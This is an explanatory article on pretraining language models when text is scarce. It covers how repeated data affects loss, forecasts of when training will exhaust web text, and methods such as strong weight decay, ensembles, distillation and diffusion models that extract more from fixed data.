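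The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 34 million parameters, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens. For one with 344 million, it was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. A plausible explanation is that a few repeats of a large pool are nearly as good as fresh text, while a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity to memorise. A pool of intermediate size is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much more of that capacity. The paper found a similar peak in simulations of linear regression, so the effect is not limited to language models.

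At the peak, the loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a run with no repeats. Loss falls so slowly with compute that even this small rise is equivalent to a large cut in compute. Although nine-tenths of its text was fresh, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a run with no repeats and 67% of the compute. The exact percentage is uncertain because it relies on a three-constant law fitted to six runs.

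Hernandez and colleagues had also drawn 10% of training tokens from a pool of repeated text and found a similar peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that Hernandez's team linked the damage to weaker induction heads, the parts of a network that recognise and continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

The spacing of repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong gave models the same tokens the same number of times, but either repeated each chunk several times in a row or went through the whole dataset once per epoch. Repeating chunks in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss, while one trained on books had not started to get worse.

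### A scarce subject in a larger mixture

A developer may have plenty of English web text but very little German or mathematics. Repeating only the scarce text is then much safer than repeating everything. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. In the main experiments, they limited the German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with unlimited English.

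The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Fifteen passes over 50 million tokens make up only 5% of a 15-billion-token run. The authors attribute the higher tolerance for repetition to the fresh English text in the rest of the run, which keeps the model from fitting the German too closely. They found similar patterns with French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers.

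Larger models overfitted the German text sooner but still reached a lower loss on it. To avoid overfitting, they needed a smaller share of German in the training mixture. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters.

These results are consistent with the finding that four or five epochs are enough for a whole dataset. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the scarce text itself, where the alternative to repetition is training on less German. Chai and Xiong compared partial repetition with fresh text from the same source, and fresh text always did better in their replicated experiments.

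### From 2 billion parameters to 2 trillion

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, while the model in the earlier example has 2 trillion. The formulas' predictions for a model that large differ so much that they can't all be right.

In that example, the first tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.016 if the developer had new text. Without it, a model of 6.3 trillion parameters has to read the same 41 trillion tokens 3.2 times. The table shows how much higher the formulas put the loss with that repetition than with new text. It also shows the formulas' results for Muennighoff and colleagues' run with 8.7 billion parameters and four epochs, where the measured loss was 0.5% higher, or about 0.011.

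| Formula | 8.7 billion parameters, 4 epochs | 6.3 trillion parameters, 3.2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Simple penalty, refitted to the 2023 runs | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Fuller penalty | 0.038 | 0.45 |
| Power of z (converted from bits per byte) | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Depending on the formula, repetition would erase almost none of the developer's gain, half of it, or more than all of it. The fuller penalty predicts an added loss nearly ten times the starting model's entire reducible loss. It fitted the small runs best, but it already overestimates the added loss more than threefold at 8.7 billion parameters. Its exponents also make the penalty grow with scale even when the ratio of text to parameters stays the same.

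Shorter extrapolations have failed too. Chai and Xiong fitted a combined formula to their models trained on a billion or more unique tokens, then applied it to runs with 5 to 20 times less text. It predicted that 12 epochs would beat one, but 12 were worse in all four cases. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most damaging number of repeats falls almost in inverse proportion to model size. If that trend continued, the most damaging number at about 62 billion parameters would be a single reading, which involves no repetition.

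When unique text grew with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed over a fiftyfold range of model sizes. This is the best reason to expect a few repeats to remain safe in much larger models. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion unique tokens has about 20 tokens per parameter, eight times the ratio in that experiment. If this ratio still determines overfitting at that size, a second pass should help nearly as much as new text. Repetition becomes riskier if the developer then enlarges the model without finding more text.

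## How much text is there, and when would training use it up?

If a developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter and its compute grows fivefold each year, it needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. The amount of text people have written grows much more slowly, so training will eventually need more than exists. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated when this would happen in *Will we run out of data?* In a revised version for Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the expected date from 2024 to 2028.

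### Counting the text on the web

The 2024 estimate multiplies three numbers:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The estimate calls for caution partly because the team used Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words.

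A token covers about 4.4 bytes of web text, so there are about 0.23 tokens per byte. These are the resulting estimates, before any allowance for quality:

| Source | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Indexed web, everything a search engine lists | 510 |
| Whole web, including text that search engines can't reach | 3,100 |

The figure for the indexed web implies about 2,000 tokens per page, or 9 kilobytes of plain text. The total could be too low if Google and Common Crawl under-represent the non-English web. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while one outside estimate puts the share for the whole web at 20%. Correcting for this difference would multiply the total by at most 2.25.

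The stock of text grows slowly. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all online text grows by about 7% a year, assuming that the text added each year is proportional to the number of people online, which is levelling off. Google's index has not grown steadily for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as new ones arrive (between 2% and 16% of links break each year), or because Google limits the size of its index. Common Crawl is growing faster. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it held over 300 billion pages and was adding 3 to 5 billion a month, or 12% to 20% a year, but many of those are new copies of pages it already had.

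A growing share of the new text is also machine-written. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found AI-generated material in 74% of newly published pages. The study counts a page if any of it is machine-written, so machines may have written less than three-quarters of the new text. But human writing must be growing more slowly than the web as a whole. Even 20% growth a year would be far below the 120% needed if compute grows fivefold each year.

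### From raw text to effective tokens

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages, so developers filter it heavily. They can also train models on the remaining text more than once. The 2024 estimate, which accounts for both, is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repeating data multiplies the effective stock by 2 to 5. To get from 510 trillion raw tokens to 300 trillion effective ones, their filter must therefore keep between 12% and 29% of the text. This is close to what developers do in practice. Epoch AI noted in August 2024 that the makers of FineWeb, a filtered web collection, had discarded about 85% of their tokens. The same filter would leave 77 trillion tokens of the indexed web. If four passes over the data are equivalent to 3.7 times as much data seen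 once, as in the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the effective stock would be 283 trillion tokens.

So a developer would have only about 80 trillion good, distinct tokens. The rest of the 300 trillion comes from reading them again.

### Projecting the demand

The team made two projections of how large training sets will become. One extends the historical trend, in which the datasets of notable language models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The other forecasts training compute and calculates the compute-optimal number of tokens for each year. The team combined the two into a single probability distribution because neither is clearly better. The historical trend could run into limits on compute, and the compute-based projection assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule.

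In the median case, demand reaches the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The team expected the largest training run by then to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which would require about 410 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. This part of the forecast therefore fits a stock of 400 trillion tokens better than one of 300 trillion, which would support only 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The difference hardly matters, though, because the interval is so wide.

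Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner. To estimate how far developers would go, the team modelled a company that maximises profit on a fixed budget for training and running its model. Customers buy more when the model is better or cheaper. If demand is only slightly sensitive to price, the company trains close to the compute-optimal ratio. If demand is more sensitive to price, the company does best with about five times as many tokens per parameter, and the stock runs out in 2027. If demand is assumed to respond more strongly to both price and quality, the best ratio is around 100 times the compute-optimal one, and the stock would have run out in 2025. Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

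### What happened to the forecast for 2024

The 2022 version separated high-quality text from low-quality text. To estimate the high-quality part, Villalobos and colleagues added up digitised books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public computer code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). They assumed that these sources make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they did in the best-known datasets of the time, and that selected web text supplies the rest. This gave about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. Training would exhaust this high-quality text in early 2024 on the compute projection and in mid-2024 on the historical one. For low-quality text, the median dates were 2040 on the compute projection and 2032 on the historical one.

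The predicted date for using up high-quality text was the one that spread. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, a newsletter for the technology news site The Information, Palazzolo took the date from Stanford's annual AI Index and called it "a worrying timeline".

In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That was more than the team's estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text, and training sets reached that size when the team had predicted. But developers didn't run out of good text, because the team had greatly underestimated the supply.

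Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for the revision. First, other researchers had found in 2023 that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Second, Muennighoff's result on repetition supplied the further factor of 2 to 5. Multiplying 11 trillion tokens by both factors gives 110 to 280 trillion, which accounts for most of the change.

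The forecast for 2028 could fail the same way if developers find a use for text that their filters now reject. The 2022 paper listed better ways of extracting good data from poor sources as one reason its own forecast might be wrong.

### How much the assumptions matter

Because demand grows so fast, even large errors in the stock move the date by only a year or two. If demand grows by a factor of g each year, multiplying the stock by k delays the date by ln k / ln g years. With g at about 2.3, between the two projections, the shifts are:

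| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The filter keeps half as much text | 10 months earlier |
| No credit for repetition (stock divided by 3.7) | 19 months earlier |
| Fivefold overtraining (2.2 times the tokens) | 12 months earlier |
| Hundredfold overtraining (10 times the tokens) | 33 months earlier |
| Three times as much usable text | 16 months later |

Counting repeated text as extra data is consistent with the experiments on small models. But the fitted formulas can't show whether models with trillions of parameters can also train on the same text a few times without harm. If repetition does harm them, training would use up the text in 2026 or 2027.

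The quality filter is harder to judge, because the share of text worth keeping depends on how much compute and text a developer has. A developer with little compute and plenty of text should be strict, since every poor token takes the place of a good one. Once a model has trained on the good text four or five times, new mediocre text may be worth more than another pass. How much more is an empirical question that a single percentage can't capture. But the table shows that the filter would have to be wrong by a factor of five to move the date by two years.

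The growth of compute matters more. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year since 2020, and listed Grok 4, which the company xAI released in mid-2025, as the largest known run in September 2026, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 5 × 10²⁸ from there takes another factor of 100. At fivefold growth that takes just under three years, which again gives 2028. But the supply of chips is growing more slowly: Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest runs grew only that fast, they would reach 5 × 10²⁸ in mid-2030. At threefold growth, about the upper limit of Ord's estimate for pretraining, it would be late 2029. (All three dates assume that Grok 4 spent its whole budget on pretraining. If it didn't, they should be later.)

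Growth in training compute appears to be slowing. If it had continued at fivefold a year after Grok 4, someone should have trained a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, but no such run is publicly known. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You of Epoch estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs (the chips used for training), when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. The article describes the slowdown as a pause in the growth of pretraining, not the end of it. A pause would delay the exhaustion of text for reasons unrelated to the supply of text.

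### What developers have used since

Epoch AI keeps a table of the training sets of notable models. These are some of the larger ones up to August 2025:

| Model | Released | Dataset (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 |
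| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) republishes Epoch's figures and defines them as counts of unique data points. Galactica's entry of 110 billion fits this definition because it counts the training text once, although the model was trained on that text more than four times.

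The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold in a year, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, which matches the historical rate in the 2024 forecast. Epoch now puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7 times a year. At that rate, the largest dataset would grow from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens to 133 trillion by April 2026 and 300 trillion by the end of that year. The two models from the summer of 2025 used less data than Qwen3, but they came from different developers, and a few months are too short to show a change of trend.

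Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 45% of the roughly 80 trillion distinct tokens that survive filtering. The larger stock estimate of 300 trillion includes the gain from training on the same text more than once. Some of Qwen3's text was synthetic and Llama 4's data included images and video, so neither model's token count is purely human text. The counts still suggest that the largest open models were within a factor of three of needing to repeat most of their data.

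Epoch's table lists gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at 150 trillion tokens, over four times as many as any other model. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, and dividing its estimated compute by six times that number gives close to 150 trillion, so Epoch may have calculated the token count from the compute. In that case, the figure would be the number of training tokens, including any repeats, and would be weak evidence of how much distinct text OpenAI has.

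Outsiders know even less about the leading closed models. The table lists no dataset size for any Claude or Gemini model, or for Grok 4. Outsiders can't tell whether these developers still have unused text, have been training on repeated text for years, or have moved on to other sources. If a closed model disappoints, a shortage of text may be the reason, but nobody outside the company can check.

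### Text that developers may not use

The estimates count text whether or not its owners allow AI training on it. Only a tiny part is openly licensed. The Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text described in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, is 8 terabytes. At 4.4 bytes per token, that is about 1.8 trillion tokens, slightly more than Chinchilla used. This is enough for a compute-optimal training run of about 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

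Everyone who trains a frontier model depends on copyrighted text. In August 2024, when it was still unsettled whether training counts as "fair use" under American law, Epoch AI argued that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total volume of available text by much. Individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a developer had used their writing, and few could afford to sue. Large publishers could sue, but they could also sell licences, and OpenAI had already reached agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media.

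This argument depends on what owners can enforce, and it could weaken as they find cheaper ways to act, such as blocking the programs that collect web pages. Still, losing half the stock would bring forward the date when training uses it up by only 10 months. Losing particular kinds of text may be more serious. Epoch acknowledged that restrictions would most affect books and reputable news, whose owners have the most to protect and the means to do it. The Chinchilla law gives every token the same weight, so a forecast based on it can't show how losing textbooks, rather than other text, would affect a model.

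Access also differs between companies. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues guessed that a single well-funded company such as Google could probably obtain 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, calls and meetings, which they considered far beyond what the public would accept.

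### Private messages

The same team estimated how much text sits on closed platforms. Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which adds up to about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Dividing by Facebook's 3.6% share of web traffic gives 3,000 trillion tokens for all such platforms. The same calculation gives a total of 1,370 trillion when based on Twitter, 580 trillion when based on Instagram and 140 trillion when based on Reddit. The team took the geometric mean of the four estimates, 760 trillion, and warned that it was accurate only to within a factor of ten.

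Messaging apps hold about as much again. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the team converted into 165 trillion tokens a year and a total of over 1,000 trillion. (They counted 4.5 tokens for an average message of 5.66 words. At 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, which would raise the total by more than half.)

Adding closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens. Even if a developer could use all of it, the extra text would delay the point when training runs out by only about a year and a half. The team doubted that anyone would use it all, because training on private messages would seriously violate their senders' privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies hold different parts of it.

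### Pictures, video and sound

Comparing images with text requires deciding how many tokens an image should count as. One study estimated that an image contains about as much information as three tokens of text. Meta's Chameleon model encodes an image as 1,024 tokens, while the most efficient methods use 32. Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis used 22 tokens for each image and each second of video. With roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text of the indexed web. Publicly available audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion.

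Allowing for uncertainty in every quantity, Epoch put the effective stock of all kinds of data at between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. The upper end takes several generous assumptions at once:

1. The web holds 2,000 trillion tokens of text. It also has 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000 trillion.
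2. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12,000 trillion.
3. Filtering removes 80%, which leaves 2,400 trillion.
4. Developers train on what remains for ten epochs, which multiplies it to over 20,000 trillion.

By Muennighoff's formula, ten epochs on the same text are worth only 7.8 epochs of new text. A larger problem with substituting video is that a second of video and a sentence may teach a model different things. The formula for loss on text has no term for images, and nobody has measured how much text a trillion image tokens would replace. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models benefited somewhat from training on an even mix of text and another kind of data, but they considered the question unsettled. People could, however, produce far more video than text. Manufacturers made seven billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded constantly, they would produce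 about 1,000 times the existing stock of online video in a year.

### Would running out of text stop progress?

Some researchers think the shortage is close and serious. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, told Fortune (2024) that "there is a serious bottleneck here", because developers who run short of data can no longer scale up their models efficiently. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, cites the figure of 300 trillion tokens and expects public text for pretraining to reach its limit soon. He also argues that models already do worst in fields where the web has little data because the data is private, expensive or undigitised. If so, a developer could run short of the text it most needs while trillions of other tokens remain unused.

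Others expect the text to run out without stopping progress, among them Villalobos and colleagues. They thought that training could not continue on public human text alone for another decade, but expected synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning to take over, because companies would spend far more on these once text became scarcer than compute. Epoch AI again judged the problem surmountable in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a method that learns more from less data in one field will probably carry over to others. It points out that the algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, and that the network design invented for text also works for sound and images. Forethought accepts in the subtitle that data bottlenecks will slow things down.

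In a July 2023 podcast that Villalobos and colleagues cite, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate. This is compatible with their median date of 2028 for when developers would use up one kind of data, because Amodei was estimating the chance that nothing adequate would replace it.

Even without more text, enlarging the model would still bring some improvement. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, the most this could achieve is about what 100 times the compute would achieve with plentiful text. Getting most of that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute, which they estimated would allow three to six more years of progress, slower each year.

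## Can better training methods learn more from the same text?

A fixed supply of text puts a floor under the loss, E + B/U^β, but researchers fitted its constants to particular training runs. Those runs shared a network design, an optimiser and a set of safeguards against overfitting, which together make up a training recipe. A different recipe would have given different constants. If a better one gets as much from one token as the old one got from m tokens, the floor becomes

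E + B/(m × U)^β

Making each token worth m tokens has the same effect as dividing B by m^β. With the refitted β of 0.366, a training method that made each token worth five would remove about 45% of the gap between the floor and E. A method that raised β would help more, because its advantage would grow with the amount of text.

While fresh text was plentiful, most pretraining research tried to save compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) instead asked how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

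### Stronger weight decay

The Stanford team trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 200 million tokens of filtered web text. They began with standard practice, choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size. Training for too many epochs raised the loss on unseen text. Increasing the model size hardly helped, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss with this approach was 3.75.

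They had not yet changed the weight decay. At each update, weight decay shrinks every parameter towards zero by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. A parameter stays large only if updates keep pushing it away from zero, which favours patterns that recur throughout the text over the quirks of single passages. The usual setting of 0.1 goes back to GPT-3. At a learning rate of 0.001, it shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per update.

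When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the other two settings, the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, or 32 times the usual value, for the two largest. Loss then fell steadily with model size. With N in billions, it followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The second term vanishes as N grows, so the predicted limit for a single, ever larger model is 3.43. This limit is extrapolated from four model sizes, which can barely test the shape of a formula with three constants. The largest model also had fewer layers than the next largest, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Refitting with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, but that only measures noise between runs, not whether the formula holds for models a hundred times larger. The authors advise treating their limits as rough estimates.

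For a single model, at least, the extrapolation is short, because the formula puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model within 0.04 of the limit. The exponent of 1.02 is about three times Chinchilla's, so the gap to the limit shrinks faster as models grow, and larger models soon have little left to gain from 200 million tokens.

Stronger weight decay also makes repeating text less harmful. With a little over one unique token per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed near 16 as model size and the amount of text grew together. Chai and Xiong, who used no weight decay, found that about four epochs worked best at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter.

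Lovelace and colleagues measured the effect as a change in one constant. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting coefficient, P, by about 70%. They then trained the models that their law recommended at each setting and compared perplexity:

| Unique tokens and compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
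| 250 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million, 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

At the stronger setting, extra compute kept helping throughout the range they tried.

Weight decay adds almost no computation to an update, but in a single pass over the text, stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. Their scaling law predicts that it lowers the loss only above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations for 250 million tokens, or 10¹⁹ for 500 million. A developer who still has enough fresh text should probably not increase weight decay.

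### Ensembles and distillation

Unlimited compute can also be used to train several models instead of one large one. Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, sets of separate models whose predictions they combined. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. For each token, the team averaged the models' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities.

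The gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of models. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, taken from earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text often contains several clues to what comes next, any one of which is usually enough. Each model tends to rely on only some of these clues, and separately trained models rely on different ones.

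The best settings for ensembles fit this account. Ensembles did best when their members trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay, so each member overfitted more but contributed something different. Training the members jointly loses most of the benefit. In early experiments, ten models trained together as one network beat a single model by only 0.02, which suggests that a mixture of experts won't provide the same benefit.

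The team then combined both approaches. For each of the four model sizes, they estimated the limit with infinitely many members, and then fitted another curve through those four limits to estimate what infinitely large members would achieve. These are the losses with 200 million unique tokens:

| Method | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best model | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
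| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

To convert these losses into amounts of text, they trained standard models on up to 1.6 billion tokens. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, but part of this saving is extrapolated. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The best single model with strong weight decay did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much.

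An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", can avoid the extra compute. The team had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt. They then trained a new model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of nine parts generated text to one part original. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters.

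The extra compute goes into training. By the 6ND estimate (six times the parameter count times the number of tokens processed), training the eight teachers and the student took roughly 50 times the compute of the best standard run.

More surprisingly, a single teacher could produce a student better than itself. When half the student's training tokens were original text, a teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44. Without the original text, the student's loss was 4.07. Everything in this experiment came from the same 200 million tokens, so the gain must come from using them better. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what the student would have learned on its own, as a two-member ensemble would.

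### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it, so a second pass over a text repeats the same prediction tasks as the first. A masked diffusion language model gets new tasks on each pass because training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to all of them. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several steps.

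When a diffusion model trains on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", one pass might hide "cat" and "mat", and the next might hide "sat on". Memorising the answer to one version helps less with the next, so the model might overfit later.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models with 100 diffusion models, trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. Fitting the effective-data formula to the results gave an R* of about 31 for ordinary models and about 500 for diffusion models. According to the fitted curves, repeated text stayed nearly as good as new for about four epochs in ordinary models and about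 100 in diffusion models.

They also tested whether the variety of exercises was responsible by training ordinary models to predict each passage's tokens in shuffled orders as well as from left to right. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of the diffusion models.

Diffusion models need far more compute to overtake ordinary ones. Earlier studies had found that they need up to 16 times as much just to match ordinary models in a single pass over the text. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion overtakes grows as U^2.17, where U is the amount of unique text, so doubling the text multiplies the compute by 4.5. By their formula, diffusion overtakes at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens, about 16,000 times what a compute-optimal single pass would use. For the developer with 41 trillion tokens in the earlier example, the figure would be nearly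 10³² operations, or about 150,000 times the starting compute.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, which draws on over 21,000 runs with repeated text, found that diffusion models do eventually overfit. The number of epochs they tolerate is proportional to U^0.39 / N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives about 1,100 epochs, an extrapolation nobody has tested. For 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion unique tokens, it gives about 250 epochs, which would take 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. If both teams' formulas held at that scale, the diffusion model would start to overfit long before it overtook an ordinary one.

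### Were the comparison models poorly regularised?

There is a more basic problem with the comparison. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which is far too weak for ordinary models on repeated text, according to Kim and colleagues. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reran the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

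| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both the ordinary model and the diffusion model, but it helped the ordinary model nearly four times as much, and the diffusion model's lead disappeared. The results were similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters. This suggests that most of diffusion's reported advantage came from comparing it with ordinary models trained with too little weight decay. It doesn't prove that ordinary models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, and the team had chosen the weight decay by tuning ordinary models.

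Random masking may still be useful without the rest of the diffusion method. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses together:

total loss = loss on normal text + λ × loss on masked text

Here λ sets how much the second loss counts. Adding the method to strong weight decay lowered the loss on unseen text by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. It also helped on computer code. The researchers estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, while using roughly twice the compute per update and none extra when the model is in use. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from masking in ordinary models, but they used the usual weak weight decay.

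The loss improved only slightly, but it did so with every random seed. The gains on tests are less convincing. The largest, from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, started from a score worse than guessing.

### The constant or the exponent?

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate data law to each of their recipes. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the predicted losses with unlimited text were all between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share an exponent and a limit, the saving in text is the same at every scale:

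saving = (A₁/A₂)^(1/exponent)

A₁ and A₂ are the numerators of the two power laws. With a shared limit of about 1.92, the reducible loss at 200 million tokens is 1.83 for the standard recipe and 1.25 for the combined recipe. The ratio is 1.46, and raising it to the power 1/0.235 gives about five, so the combined recipe needs about a fifth as much text to reach the same loss. This evidence suggests that better training lowers the numerator but doesn't change the exponent, as theories that attribute the exponent to the text itself would predict.

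The evidence covers only four amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. If the results are extrapolated from 200 million to 41 trillion tokens, a factor of about 200,000, a difference in exponents as small as 0.23 versus 0.24 could turn a fivefold saving into anything from threefold to ninefold, even if the limits were identical.

The choice of formula matters still more. Xu and colleagues replaced the Chinchilla law with a formula shaped like the one Videau and colleagues used, but with the exponents tied together. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the loss of runs with 400 million to within about 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. For infinitely large models, it gives a data exponent of 0.125 and a loss floor of 0.31 with unlimited text. Both teams used text from the same public collection and fitted their small runs well, but Videau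 and colleagues' floor is near 1.9. These fits therefore don't establish how much text a better recipe would save a developer who has trillions of tokens.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

None of these papers tested its method on a frontier-scale model. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, Prabhudesai and colleagues 500 million, and Xu and colleagues 400 million, while Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their fitted exponents at the scales used in practice. Larger diffusion models exist, such as LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. LLaDA shows that diffusion can work at that size, but it doesn't show that diffusion needs less text.

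In the closest thing to a practical test, Kim and colleagues took an already trained model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold reduction in data. That figure is generous, because about half of the improvement over the default method came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which the 73-billion-token run did not use. Strong weight decay did not help here.

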